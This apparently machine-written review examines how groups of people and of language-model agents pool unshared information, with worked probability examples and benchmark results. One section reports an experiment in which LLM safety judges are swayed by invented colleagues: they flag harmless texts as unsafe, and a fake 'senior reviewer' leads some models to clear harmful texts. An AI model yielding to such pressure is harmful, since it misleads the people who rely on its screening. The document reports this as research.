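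On school mathematics problems where only a minority of agents had the right answer, AgentAuditor chose that answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for a model that judged the agents' full reasoning. On harder competition problems, the figures were 82% and 73%. A majority vote would by definition fail on all of these problems. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the right answer on 97% of the school problems and 92% of the competition problems.

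Across four benchmarks, AgentAuditor beat majority voting by about 3.2 points on average. With a stronger model on school mathematics, the gain was less than one point, because the majority was rarely wrong. Yang and colleagues note that their method can't help when no agent has proposed the right answer, so it would do nothing for the sealant. It might rescue the bolt test, but only if the inspector had written down the reason for voting no, since a tally of votes would not include it.

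### What a verdict leaves out

Chu and Shen measure how much a group loses when its members report probabilities instead of facts. They score forecasts by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A forecaster who was certain and right scores zero, and one who said 50% scores log 2, or about 0.69. The reporting loss is

Δ = R(P) − R(U)

where R(P) is the lowest average log loss that anyone could achieve from the members' exact probabilities, and R(U) is the lowest achievable from all their evidence. Because the definition assumes that every member calculates perfectly, any loss comes from the form of the report.

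In the connector example, each agent reports 50% whichever type it has seen, so R(P) is 0.69. Someone who knew both types could be certain, so R(U) is zero. The reporting loss is therefore the full 0.69, so the reports are no more useful than a coin toss.

In the fuller version of the task, the combined probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, but this score overstates how well they worked. Most of the possible orders and products did not match, so always answering "no match" would have scored between 42 and 46.

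Sometimes, though, probabilities are enough. Chu and Shen also had three agents each read a sensor that was right 70% of the time, alongside an inspection result that all of them could see. Given the machine's true condition, the readings were independent of each other. In that case, a group can recover the right probability by adding up the members' log odds and then subtracting the shared evidence that it has counted too often. With n members, the rule is

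log odds of the group = sum of the members' log odds − (n − 1) × log odds from the shared evidence alone

With this rule, both versions of the main model recovered the right probability for all 32 combinations of readings. Averaging the agents' probabilities did worse. Adding the log odds without the subtraction did worse still on average, because it counted the shared inspection three times.

The same rule would preserve the inspector's warning. If the shared facts alone imply a 1% chance of failure and three members know nothing else, the subtraction cancels their three estimates of 1% and leaves the inspector's 29%. A simple average would give 8%, and a majority vote would give approval. Separate judgment can therefore preserve a lone warning if members report exact probabilities and the group combines them properly. Real reviewers would find that difficult, because they would have to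 agree on what the shared facts imply and accurately estimate the chance of failure from a single failed test.

No such rule can recover the sealant, because its clues matter only in combination. When Chu and Shen varied the share of evidence of this kind, the larger model's actual shortfall was within 0.02 of the calculated reporting loss in all nine settings.

The members don't necessarily need a discussion. On the connector task, a single reader got all 60 answers right after a simple program had copied the relevant facts to it. When the agents took turns choosing facts to send, the smaller model got 50 right and the larger one 53, and every mistake came after an agent left out a relevant fact. The limit on message length partly caused these omissions, because the first speaker had three relevant facts but room for only about two. Agents that chose their facts independently had more room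 each and got all 60 right.

Conversation is more useful when members don't know which of their facts matter. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had a table of up to 64 error codes and another knew which code had come up. With a tight limit on message length, sending as many entries as would fit gave the right answer in 74 of 100 cases. When the second agent could name the code first, both main models were right in all 100. A more compact format removed this advantage because the whole table then fitted into one message. The structures engineer is like the agent with the table. Unless somebody asks about batch 12, the engineer would have to report how the store had kept every batch of every part.

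## The view that a lone warning deserves no special weight

An inspector who objects alone may have seen a problem that the others missed or may have made a mistake. On this view, a board should judge a lone warning on its evidence and give it no extra weight because only one member raised it. Anyone who holds this view has reason to distrust much of the research on hidden profiles, because the researchers decide in advance that the facts known to single members lead to the right answer. A group that always followed the rarest fact would do very well in these experiments but might do badly elsewhere.

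Facts that many people know have often been checked by more people. Lightle and colleagues found that groups usually corrected members' errors about shared facts but had no way to correct errors about unshared ones. A group therefore has some reason to trust an unshared fact less, even when the member who knows it is honest and careful.

### How typical hidden profiles are

In Stasser and Titus's small example, each of the three people knows all four facts for B but only three of the seven for A. Suppose that each person instead received seven of the eleven facts at random. A person would lean towards B only if they received all four facts for B, which happens in 35 of the 330 possible selections, or 10.6%. All three would lean towards B in only about one in 840 meetings (0.106³ = 0.0012), and at least two would do so in about 3% of meetings.

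But organisations do not distribute facts at random. By the time a capsule reaches a launch board, engineers will usually have fixed the faults that everyone knew about, so the remaining faults are more likely to be ones few people know about. Bad news also tends to reach one specialist first. These are reasons to expect more hidden profiles on a safety board than chance would produce, but we can't infer from them how many more.

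Lightle and colleagues also point out that a team that fails to share everything doesn't always decide badly, though it often will when there is a hidden profile. If the shared facts already support the right answer, the group can neglect the rest and still be right.

One reply is that boards exist for cases in which the shared facts are not enough. *Process gains in group decision making* describes hidden profiles as tasks in which groups have the potential to outperform individuals. When the shared facts are enough, any member could have made the decision alone. Hidden profiles could therefore be uncommon and still be the main reason to meet.

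Other doubts concern how participants receive their facts. Reimer, Kuendig and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of the information environment on group discussions and decisions*, note that earlier studies typically used "a very specific information environment" in which each fact described only one option. They compared this with common cues, which give the same kind of information about every option, such as each candidate's position on parking. Groups with common cues favoured shared information less in their discussions and chose the hidden best option more often. A launch checklist that records the same test for every part is a little like a set of common cues, while a single report of a failed bolt is more like the facts in the earlier studies.

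*Can simple group heuristics detect hidden profiles in randomly generated environments* (2005) tested simulated groups on randomly generated distributions of facts, only some of which contained a hidden profile. Performance depended on whether the facts that members shared and exchanged were valid guides to the right choice. The best method overall was for members to pool what they knew and compare the options one cue at a time, instead of adding up all the points for each option. A board using such a method might first ask whether any essential part had failed a test. The bolt would then come up because it was an essential part that had failed, regardless of how many members knew about it.

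Failure rates also depend on how people understand their task. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery whose critical clues were divided among them. Of the groups that thought they had enough evidence to identify the murderer, 67% succeeded, compared with 35% of those that thought the evidence was insufficient. The 18% success rate in the 1985 election study is therefore a poor estimate for groups in general.

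Participants in most of these experiments also form a preference before they meet. *Simple Heuristics and Information Sharing in Groups* (2013) reviews two experiments and concludes that groups can solve hidden profiles if members arrive without preconceived opinions and the information comes as common cues. This fits the professorship experiment, in which students who had not named a favourite made much better use of the same facts.

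It is doubtful that many real groups meet that condition. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports an experiment with 180 students in sixty groups. The groups did worse when members began by exchanging their preferences, and Mojzisch, one of the researchers, told the magazine that 90% of group discussions start that way. Launch boards seldom meet the condition either, so the laboratory tasks may be quite realistic in this respect.

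### What one objection among five is worth

Even if hidden profiles are common, a board must decide how seriously to take a particular objection. Suppose, as before, that each of five reviewers has a 0.6 chance of flagging a hazard whose evidence they have seen and a 0.1 chance of flagging a harmless proposal. One reviewer flags the proposal and four approve it. To update the odds of a hazard, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of this result if there is a hazard divided by its chance if there is none.

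If all five saw the same evidence and judged it independently, the multiplier is

(0.6 × 0.4⁴) / (0.1 × 0.9⁴) = 0.0154 / 0.0656 = 0.23

If one member flags a hazard and four approve, the odds of a hazard fall to about a quarter of what they were. The flag multiplies the odds by six, but each approval multiplies them by 0.4/0.9.

If only the flagger had the evidence, the other four would see an ordinary proposal either way. Each would approve it with a chance of 0.9 whether or not there was a hazard, so the multiplier is

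(0.6 × 0.9⁴) / (0.1 × 0.9⁴) = 6

When only the flagger had the evidence, the other members' approvals don't change the probability of a hazard. If one proposal in a hundred is dangerous, the warning raises that probability from 1% to 5.7%, and the board should stop the launch if missing a hazard is more than about 17 times as bad as a needless delay. When everyone had the evidence, the approvals outweigh the warning and the probability falls to 0.24%. The board should then stop the launch only if missing a hazard is more than about 420 times as bad as a needless delay.

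The votes are identical in both cases, so the board needs to know why the flagger stands alone. Often it can only estimate this. Let q be the chance that a hazard, if there were one, would be visible only to the inspector, and assume that otherwise all five would have the evidence. The multiplier is then

6q + 0.23(1 − q)

which is above 1 whenever q is more than about 0.13. A lone objection should therefore increase the board's concern unless it is fairly sure that the others could have seen the same problem. For a bench test that only the inspector attended, q is close to 1. For a storm in a forecast that everyone has read, it is close to zero, and an objection from the inspector should reassure the board slightly if four others have looked at the forecast and approved.

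The reassurance also depends on the reviewers making independent mistakes. When Hu and Qu had six language models judge harmless texts alone, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.33. Suppose our five reviewers' judgments were that correlated for both dangerous and harmless proposals, because some proposals look worse than others to everyone. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of such correlation, the multiplier when everyone has the evidence would rise from 0.23 to 0.99. The lone flag would then barely change the odds, because four approvals from reviewers who tend to miss the same things are much weaker evidence of safety than four independent approvals.

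### When the rare facts are wrong

Researchers can test the sceptics' main complaint by building tasks in which rare facts are sometimes misleading. Imel and colleagues did this with CrossProfile, a benchmark for the step where a system compresses a discussion into a short memory for a final decision-maker. They wanted to know whether the memory should favour facts that few agents had stated.

On HiddenBench, giving priority to rare facts seemed to help. The researchers scripted the discussions so that the agents stated every fact, then limited the memory to about 60% of the full length. With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the rarest facts first led to the right decision 88% of the time, compared with 42% for keeping facts at random and 51% for a written summary.

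This result is less impressive than it looks, because the shared facts in HiddenBench always point to a wrong option and no task penalises the rule by making the rare facts misleading. Accuracy was 91% with only the unshared facts in memory, about 70% with all the facts, 35% with an empty memory and 6% with only the shared facts. A decision-maker therefore does best on this benchmark by ignoring everything the whole group knows.

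CrossProfile has 60 scenarios, each with four agents, three options and 12 facts. Five facts support the right option, three are decoys that favour a competitor, and four are irrelevant. The decoys are true and concern the stated criteria. In one scenario, a hospital must choose a scanner supplier on price, electrical safety and speed of repair. The right choice is Ostrava Clinical, and one decoy is that a batch of its scanners failed a leakage test during an earlier contract. The failure counts against Ostrava, but the company's lower price, quick repairs and clean recent audit, together with two points against its main competitor, outweigh it.

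The wording of the facts stays the same, but each of the three groups of facts is either shared by all the agents or divided among them. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of each scenario and 480 tasks in total. The right option always has two more points in its favour than against it, and each competitor has as many points for it as against it.

The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with each kind of memory, averaged over the versions with shared and unshared irrelevant facts. The memory with all 12 facts had no length limit.

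| Who holds the facts | Rarest facts first | Random facts | Relevant facts first | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts unshared, decoys shared | 94% | 56% | 75% | 53% |
| Supporting facts shared, decoys unshared | 29% | 74% | 70% | 90% |
| Both shared | 63% | 61% | 72% | 77% |
| Both unshared | 70% | 66% | 73% | 73% |
| Average | 64.0% | 64.5% | 72.6% | 73.1% |

The rule of keeping rare facts does extremely well in the top row, which is the usual hidden profile. In the second row, where single members hold the misleading facts, it does worse than an empty memory, which gave 42%. Over all eight versions, it was no better than choosing facts at random. Llama-3.1-8B gave almost the same averages, 63.0% and 63.4%. With two newer DeepSeek models, the rule's results also depended on who held the misleading facts.

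A board cannot use these averages to decide how often to trust a rare fact, because CrossProfile includes equal numbers of every arrangement and real organisations may not encounter them equally often. The averages do show that the benefit of favouring rare facts comes from the arrangement. Once Imel and colleagues accounted for how far the facts in the memory favoured the right option, the rule that had chosen those facts made no detectable difference. Qwen2.5-7B was right 13.5% of the time when the memory left the right option two points behind, 76% when it was two points ahead and 96% when it was at least four points ahead.

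CrossProfile also counts every relevant fact as one point, so no fact can settle a decision alone. A past leakage failure may deserve only one point in a choice between suppliers. But if a bolt from the batch used to release the parachute fails a test, that result could reasonably outweigh five successful flights, because the flights show that the design can work while the test suggests that this batch may not. The sceptics would accept a board giving the test more weight for this reason, since the board would be judging the result's importance.

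### Keeping what is relevant

An alternative is to keep the facts that are relevant to the decision and drop the rest, regardless of who knows them. Imel and colleagues had each model sort the facts by relevance to the stated criteria, without telling it who held each fact, and then filled the memory with the relevant ones first.

This filter still failed to protect the right option in the usual hidden profile. When the irrelevant facts were also unshared, it scored 22 points lower than the rarest-first rule with Qwen2.5-7B and 20 points lower with Llama-3.1-8B. A perfect filter using the researchers' own labels also scored lower, by 23 and 31 points, so poor sorting was not the cause. The memory had room for only some of the facts, and the decoys were just as relevant as the facts that supported the right answer. The rarest-first rule excluded the decoys only because everyone knew them.

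This comparison is harsh on the relevance filter because it uses the arrangement that best suits the rarest-first rule. Across all eight versions, the filter's accuracy ranged from 67% to 78% with the two small models, while the rarest-first rule's ranged from 18% to 97%. A board that does not know whether its rare facts are sound would do better to keep relevant facts than rare ones.

When the models did their own filtering, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 77% of the relevant facts that favoured an option but only 48% of those that counted against one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 95% and 71%. A system that asks such a model to remove irrelevant remarks from the minutes could therefore be more likely to delete a warning, such as a failed test, than a favourable result. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found nearly all the relevant facts, so better models may largely avoid this problem.

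### Counting who stated a fact

In the usual hidden profile, Qwen2.5-7B was only about 53% accurate when given a memory with all the facts, even though the facts favoured the right option by two points. This was partly because each line began with a tag listing the agents who had stated the fact. Shared facts had four names and unshared facts had one, and the model gave more weight to facts with more names.

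Imel and colleagues confirmed this by removing the tags without reordering the facts. In the version with unshared irrelevant facts, accuracy rose by 14 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, 13 for Llama-3.1-8B and 24 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which went from 73% to 97%. Assigning the same tags to facts at random raised accuracy by about 13 points for both small models, so the models were responding to the names rather than each line's position.

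The common-knowledge effect that Gigone and Hastie found in people could arise simply because a shared fact had influenced more members before the group met. Here, a single reader saw every fact once and still favoured the facts with more names attached.

Giving more weight to a fact that four people report makes sense if they observed it separately. In CrossProfile, the researchers gave the shared facts to all four agents, so the agents' agreement on those facts added no evidence. The same thing happens on a board whose members have all read one briefing. If four of them report that the software passed its checks, they may all be repeating one sentence from the same engineer. Their report would then have only one original source, as does the inspector's account of the bolt test.

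However, removing the name tags lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 11 points when the supporting facts were shared and the decoys were not. The model's preference for widely stated facts had been helping it reach the right answer, as the sceptics would expect. A more useful tag would record where a fact came from, so that a reader could tell four separate observations from one repeated four times.

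### Facts that never reach the memory

All these results come from scripted discussions in which the agents stated everything they knew. Imel and colleagues also let agents discuss the HiddenBench tasks freely for two rounds. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, only 1.7% of the unshared facts appeared in full in any message.

That figure probably understates how much the agents disclosed. The researchers searched for each fact's exact wording, ignoring minor formatting differences, so they missed paraphrases. They also prompted agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which left little room to quote several facts.

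The decisions suggest that much of the evidence was missing anyway. A reader with the full transcript chose correctly 26% of the time, compared with 36% for a reader with no notes and 90% for one with all the facts. Most tasks have three options, so guessing would succeed about a third of the time. The reader with the transcript did worse than the one with no notes because the transcript mainly passed on the group's wrong conclusion.

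Asking agents to state their evidence before recommending an option raised the accuracy of a reader with the full transcript from 31% to 56% for Llama-3.1-8B, but had no detectable effect for Qwen2.5-7B. For agents like these, whether a lone warning deserves special weight hardly matters if the agent that has it never shares it with the group.

### Alarms without reasons

Sceptics also worry that a group told to respect lone warnings will start to respond to any alarm. Language models may already do so. Hu and Qu had their six models judge each text a second time after showing them messages from six invented colleagues. The colleagues all abstained in one condition and all gave the wrong verdict in another, with lines such as "My current choice is A." The panel flagged a text if at least four of the six models voted to flag it.

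| | Average model, harmless texts flagged | Panel, harmless texts flagged | Average model, harmful texts missed | Panel, harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Colleagues gave the wrong verdict | 87.5% | 100% | 22.1% | 7.7% |

One harmless text asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when they judged it alone, and all six called it unsafe after seeing the messages. The panel called all 1,483 harmless texts unsafe in this way. Some models resisted, but never more than two on the same text, so the majority always outvoted them. A panel that flags every harmless text provides no useful warning when it flags a harmful one.

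When a model disagreed with the verdict in its colleagues' messages, it switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. This seems to contradict the view that groups give warnings too little weight, at least for language models that screen texts.

The models behind this average differed widely, however. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B almost always followed a push towards "unsafe" and seldom followed one towards "safe". Qwen2.5-7B followed both more than 95% of the time, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B seldom followed either. Among OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to "unsafe" on every harmless text it had first called safe, but GPT-4.1-mini switched on only 8% to 20% of them, depending on the set of texts. The newer GPT-5.4-mini switched on between 12% and 58%.

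Status could also lead models to miss harm. When a single "senior reviewer" declared harmful texts safe in another condition, Qwen2.5-7B reversed 99% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B reversed 76%, though two of the six models never did. For a launch board whose flight director is keen to fly, this kind of pressure may be a greater danger than too many alarms.

On two of the sets of texts, Hu and Qu varied how many of the colleagues called a harmless text unsafe. When one colleague did so instead of none, which is the case closest to a lone warning, Qwen2.5-7B switched 29% of texts from safe to unsafe, up from 6%, and Llama-3.1-8B switched 78%, up from 44%. Telling these models to take lone objections more seriously would probably produce more false alarms, as a veto already does.

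In these results, the colleagues gave verdicts without reasons and the models could read the whole text themselves, so nobody had a fact that the others lacked. Under these conditions, one flag among five should make a hazard less likely. If six independent reviewers flagged a hazard, each flag would multiply the odds of one by six. A model that followed six flags would therefore be reasoning sensibly if the colleagues were real, but they did not exist. The panel then made the mistake worse by counting six votes that all rested on the same message.

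The bolt test differs because it gives the board something it did not know. If the inspector says only "unsafe", the others cannot tell whether they have overlooked something or the inspector has misjudged what they all saw. If the inspector describes Tuesday's test, they learn that they approved the launch without seeing the evidence, so their approvals are weak evidence that the bolts will work. The inspector's reasons could still be persuasive and wrong, like those in Hao and colleagues' experiment, but the board can check them against the test report.

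## Whether making members disclose what they know is enough

A board cannot weigh the bolt test until the inspector has mentioned it, so an obvious remedy is to make every member say what they know. If unstated facts were the only problem, groups that did this would decide about as well as groups whose members all had the facts from the start. Groups of language models have sometimes come close to that standard, but groups of people have done so less reliably.

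### Expert roles and written lists

The simplest procedure is to tell the group which member is the expert on each subject. Stewart and Stasser found in 1995 that groups told this mentioned more of their unshared facts. Nicholson and colleagues reported that knowing who knows what can also improve decisions.

A chair could do the same by saying at the start of the review that the inspector has this week's bench tests. That would prompt the inspector to report them and explain why nobody else can confirm the result, which might make the others less likely to discount it. Such an announcement would help less with the sealant, because nobody knows beforehand that the software lead's old job is relevant to the parachute.

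Written lists help the group see what is missing, but they preserve mistakes, as the checklists in Lightle and colleagues' experiment did. Chu and Shen avoid this problem with language models by having each agent select facts by number and a program copy the values unaltered to a final reader. An agent can still leave out an important fact or send nothing, but it cannot misquote a fact. A human board can do the same by circulating the test report itself instead of the inspector's account of it.

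### Exchanging facts before deciding

Li and colleagues designed a two-stage protocol for the agents in HiddenBench. In the two-round exchange stage, each agent states one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. In the decision stage, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. The researchers ran 18 tasks five times each with groups of four.

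| | Ordinary discussion | Exchange, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

The agents must have been good at choosing which facts to state. In the evacuation task, if each agent had stated four of its eight facts at random, it would have included its one private fact half the time, and all four agents would have done so in only about 6% of discussions. Asking for a reason to doubt the leading option probably helped, because in a hidden profile most of the facts against that option are unshared.

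The protocol still did less well than forced disclosure, which had raised GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash above 90% on the same tasks. Li and colleagues did not test the protocol's parts separately, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the facts, the objections or the final summaries. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the secretary's summaries alone had done almost as well as the whole protocol.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared arrangements that differed in what the agents passed to one another. Four copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a newer open model, attempted all 65 HiddenBench tasks under each arrangement.

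| What the agents exchanged | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Messages on a common board | 36.9% |
| Answers and reasons, in two rounds of debate | 68.8% |
| Answers and reasons, in three rounds, knowing that their facts differed | 84.1% |
| All their facts, with comments attached | 88.1% |
| Only their own private facts | 95.9% |

A single agent with all the facts and the same computing budget scored 94.2%, so starting with divided information did not lower the score of agents that forwarded bare facts. Forwarding used about as much text as six agents answering alone, while the two-round debate used nearly as much as nine.

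Comments on the facts seem to have done harm. Accuracy was about eight points lower when agents attached them, although every fact was still available. In one case that He and colleagues describe, an argument misled even the agent that had all the facts. In ordinary debate, agents drew conclusions from the facts they had, and their readers adopted those conclusions instead of asking for the facts they lacked. A board might therefore do better to collect everyone's test results before anyone recommends launching. Asking for evidence first may not be enough, since it helped only one of two small models in Imel and colleagues' experiment.

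However, agents can limit what they forward to their private facts only if somebody has marked which facts are private. Board members can guess that their colleagues have not seen a particular test report, but they seldom know exactly which facts the others lack.

### Steering the discussion

Instead of giving every agent the same instructions, a system can watch the discussion and decide what it needs next. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, do this one message at a time. After each message, every agent reports how probable it thinks each option is. The system averages these probabilities and calculates six measures of the discussion:

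- Uncertainty is the entropy of the average probabilities, −Σ p log p, divided by the logarithm of the number of options. It is 0 when the group is certain and 1 when it thinks all the options are equally likely.
- Disagreement is the average distance between each agent's probabilities and the group's. The distance used is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.
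- Redundancy, from 0 to 1, is how far the latest message repeats earlier ones.
- Evidence gain, also from 0 to 1, is a language model's estimate of how much the latest message adds in new, relevant facts.
- Cost is the number of words so far, divided by 1,000.
- Premature consensus is the average probability of the leading option multiplied by one minus the evidence gain. It counts only in the early rounds, and only if that probability is above 0.7 and the evidence gain is below 0.3.

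Suppose four agents reviewing the capsule assign an average probability of 0.8 to launch being the right decision. The latest message only repeats the forecast, so its evidence gain is 0.1. The premature consensus score is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72.

A controller uses the six measures to choose one of four interventions. It can challenge the leading option, ask an agent to clarify a disagreement, seek one new fact, or route the discussion to somebody who has said little. The system picks the agent whose probabilities differ most from the average for a challenge or a clarification, and the agent that has spoken least for the other two. In the capsule example, high confidence and weak recent evidence would lead to a challenge, and an inspector who privately doubted the launch would speak. With the sealant, nobody disagrees, so only the rule that picks the agent that has spoken least could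 bring in the quiet structures engineer.

The simplest controller applies fixed thresholds to the measures. Averaged over 12 models, it got 83% of HiddenBench tasks right. Agents that simply took turns got 26%, and agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them got about 70%. Another version, in which a language model chose the interventions, averaged 80%.

The comparison with taking turns exaggerates the benefit of steering. In their prompts, Babu and colleagues label each agent's private facts as visible only to that agent, and tell the agent to share evidence that would help the group. The scores for taking turns come from discussions without either feature. In Li and colleagues' tests, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was enough to double their accuracy.

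Other tests suggest that repeated requests for facts account for most of the improvement. When Babu and colleagues removed one intervention at a time, average accuracy fell by 4.6 points without routing, 3.8 without requests for new evidence, and 1.2 without challenges. It did not change without clarifications. The rule for choosing speakers was slightly better than taking turns on one measure and slightly worse on another. Always choosing the agent that disagreed most was clearly worse than either.

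The length of the discussion also seemed to matter. In a test with Qwen3-8B that picked interventions partly at random, two versions of the system averaged almost ten messages and were right 83% of the time. A version that stopped after about three messages was right 65% of the time, and one that stopped after about five was right 63% of the time. Most of the tasks have four agents, so after three messages at least one agent has said nothing.

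### What the guarantee covers

Consilience also comes with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee concerns the conduct of the discussion, not the decision. The system combines the six measures into one score, J. Uncertainty, disagreement, redundancy, cost and premature consensus raise J, while evidence gain lowers it, and a lower score is better. Before each message, the system can try out every intervention on a copy of the discussion. The regret of an intervention is

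J after that intervention − the lowest J after any available intervention

The researchers record the controller's regrets in a set of calibration discussions. If n of these discussions reach a given round and the target probability is 1 − α, the threshold for that round is the kth smallest regret, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 20 discussions and a target of 90%, k is 19. If the new discussion is like the calibration ones, there is at least a 90% chance that the regret of the controller's proposal will be no greater than the threshold. When a proposal's regret exceeds the threshold, the system replaces the proposal with the intervention that has the lowest regret.

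A group with a low J can still be wrong. Four agents that have become confident and unanimous about launching may have an excellent score if their messages seemed informative and they took more than a few rounds. Babu and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't cover the final answer or all the rounds of a discussion taken together.

The check also seems to have improved accuracy only slightly, if at all. The fixed-threshold controller averaged 83% with the check and 82% without it on the same 12 models, though the two sets of tasks may have differed slightly. This is not very surprising, because the system has to try every intervention to measure regret, so it could simply carry out the best one each time.

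### Two experiments with a model as facilitator

The same idea can be tried on people, with a language model as facilitator. Two large experiments did this and reached opposite results.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave 281 online groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities for an international sporting event. When all the facts were counted, with plus one for each good fact and minus one for each bad fact, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But in every member's own briefing, Myloria scored highest, with 3 points to Eldoron's 1 or 2.

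Some groups had no help, and some saw a single reminder that people might have different information and should share it. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth person or GPT-4o, whose job was to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities.

| | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no help | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
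| Groups in which every member added a fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose stated facts favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Only GPT-4o reliably increased how many of the 30 facts members mentioned. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, and drew in people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. The differences in the final choices were small enough to be due to chance.

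The last two rows of the table show two separate problems. The extra facts hardly changed how often the stated evidence favoured Eldoron, perhaps because GPT-4o encouraged groups to cover all three cities evenly rather than look for evidence against the favourite. Groups also often did not follow the evidence they had stated. Without help, 60% mentioned enough to put Eldoron ahead, but only 31% chose it. Points for or against Myloria were more strongly associated with the choice than those about Eldoron, as we would expect if members kept judging the evidence in light of their first preference.

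Some of these choices may not have been mistakes. The researchers set the points themselves, and a group might sensibly care more about transport than humidity. Alsobay and colleagues did not include groups with full information, so we don't know how many would have chosen Eldoron after seeing every fact.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* found a large improvement. Its 138 groups of three had to choose which of three academics to hire, each rated on ten attributes as average, good or exceptional. For each candidate, all three members knew the same four ratings, and each member also knew two that the others lacked. GPT-5 posted messages to the whole group in one condition and served as a private assistant to each member in another. The model followed the chat and intervened when it judged that a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or an argument for another candidate would help.

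Without facilitation, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) succeeded, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with either kind of facilitation. Groups without help mentioned an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned reliably more (2.3), but groups with private assistants did not (1.9).

### Agreement and disclosure

The study's definition of success explains much of this. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a two-to-one vote for that candidate counted as a failure. Facilitated groups sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement and were much more likely to vote unanimously for some candidate. The first row below shows the numbers implied by the reported odds ratios.

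| | No facilitation | Private assistants | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that voted unanimously | 23 of 46 | 37 of 46 | 38 of 46 |
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

When groups agreed, they were right about as often with a facilitator as without one. Facilitation mainly turned split votes into unanimous ones. Compared with the condition without a facilitator, each facilitated condition had 11 more groups united behind the right candidate and only three or four more united behind a wrong one. If a majority vote had been enough, the improvement might have been much smaller. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, all members reported the same decision in about 90% of groups, so a facilitator had little room to help by producing agreement.

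We can also estimate how much of the improvement came from better information. The researchers counted how many members of each group had seen enough by the end to work out that candidate A was best. All three members had seen enough in 15 of the unaided groups, and 9 of those 15 voted unanimously for A. The same was true in 12 of the groups with private assistants, of which 10 voted unanimously for A, and in 19 of the groups with a shared facilitator, of which 13 did.

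If the unaided groups had been as well informed as those with a shared facilitator, but had still turned what they knew into correct votes at their own usual rates, about 36% would have succeeded instead of 32.6%. Better information therefore accounts for only about three of the 24 points gained. This estimate is rough because some of the rates come from as few as three groups. Some groups also succeeded when nobody seemed to have seen enough, by luck or because a member had said something vague but useful, such as that A had the most exceptional ratings.

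The hiring task was easier to finish once members had disclosed the facts. The instructions defined the best candidate as the one with the most exceptional ratings, and the facilitator's summaries listed those ratings for each candidate, so a reader could find the answer by counting. The groups choosing a city also had a facilitator who was supposed to keep score, but nobody had told them how to count the points.

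The starting positions also differed. In the hiring task, each member's information favoured a different candidate, so one of the three began with the right answer, A, and could argue for it from the start. In the city task, all five began with the same wrong answer, and a member with facts in favour of Eldoron had no reason to think it was best. In this respect, a launch board is more like the hiring groups when a single bolt test has failed, because the inspector already has a reason to object, and more like the city groups when the clues about the sealant are scattered among its members.

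The two facilitators also had different information. The prompt for GPT-5's shared version listed which member knew about which attributes, but not the ratings themselves. This was a little like giving the chair a list of expert roles. GPT-4o had no such list and had to infer from the chat who might still have something to add.

Because of these differences, we can't tell which feature made one facilitator succeed and the other fail. A safety board should also be wary of copying the successful one, because a split vote can be a warning. Half of the unaided hiring groups ended split, compared with fewer than a fifth of the facilitated ones. If the inspector still objects after an hour of discussion, the board may be safer with a recorded vote of three to one than with an assistant that helps everybody agree.

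### Using the facts once they are out

Researchers can give every member of a group all the facts before discussion, which separates the effect of dividing information from the difficulty of using it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, with a task in which a leader and two workers divide up ten jobs. Each job uses resources, some of which belong to one agent and some to the whole team, and each agent normally sees only part of what is available. The score is the value of the final plan as a percentage of the best possible plan's value. A plan scores zero if it needs more resources than the team has.

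| Model | Discussion with divided facts | One agent with all the facts | Discussion with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

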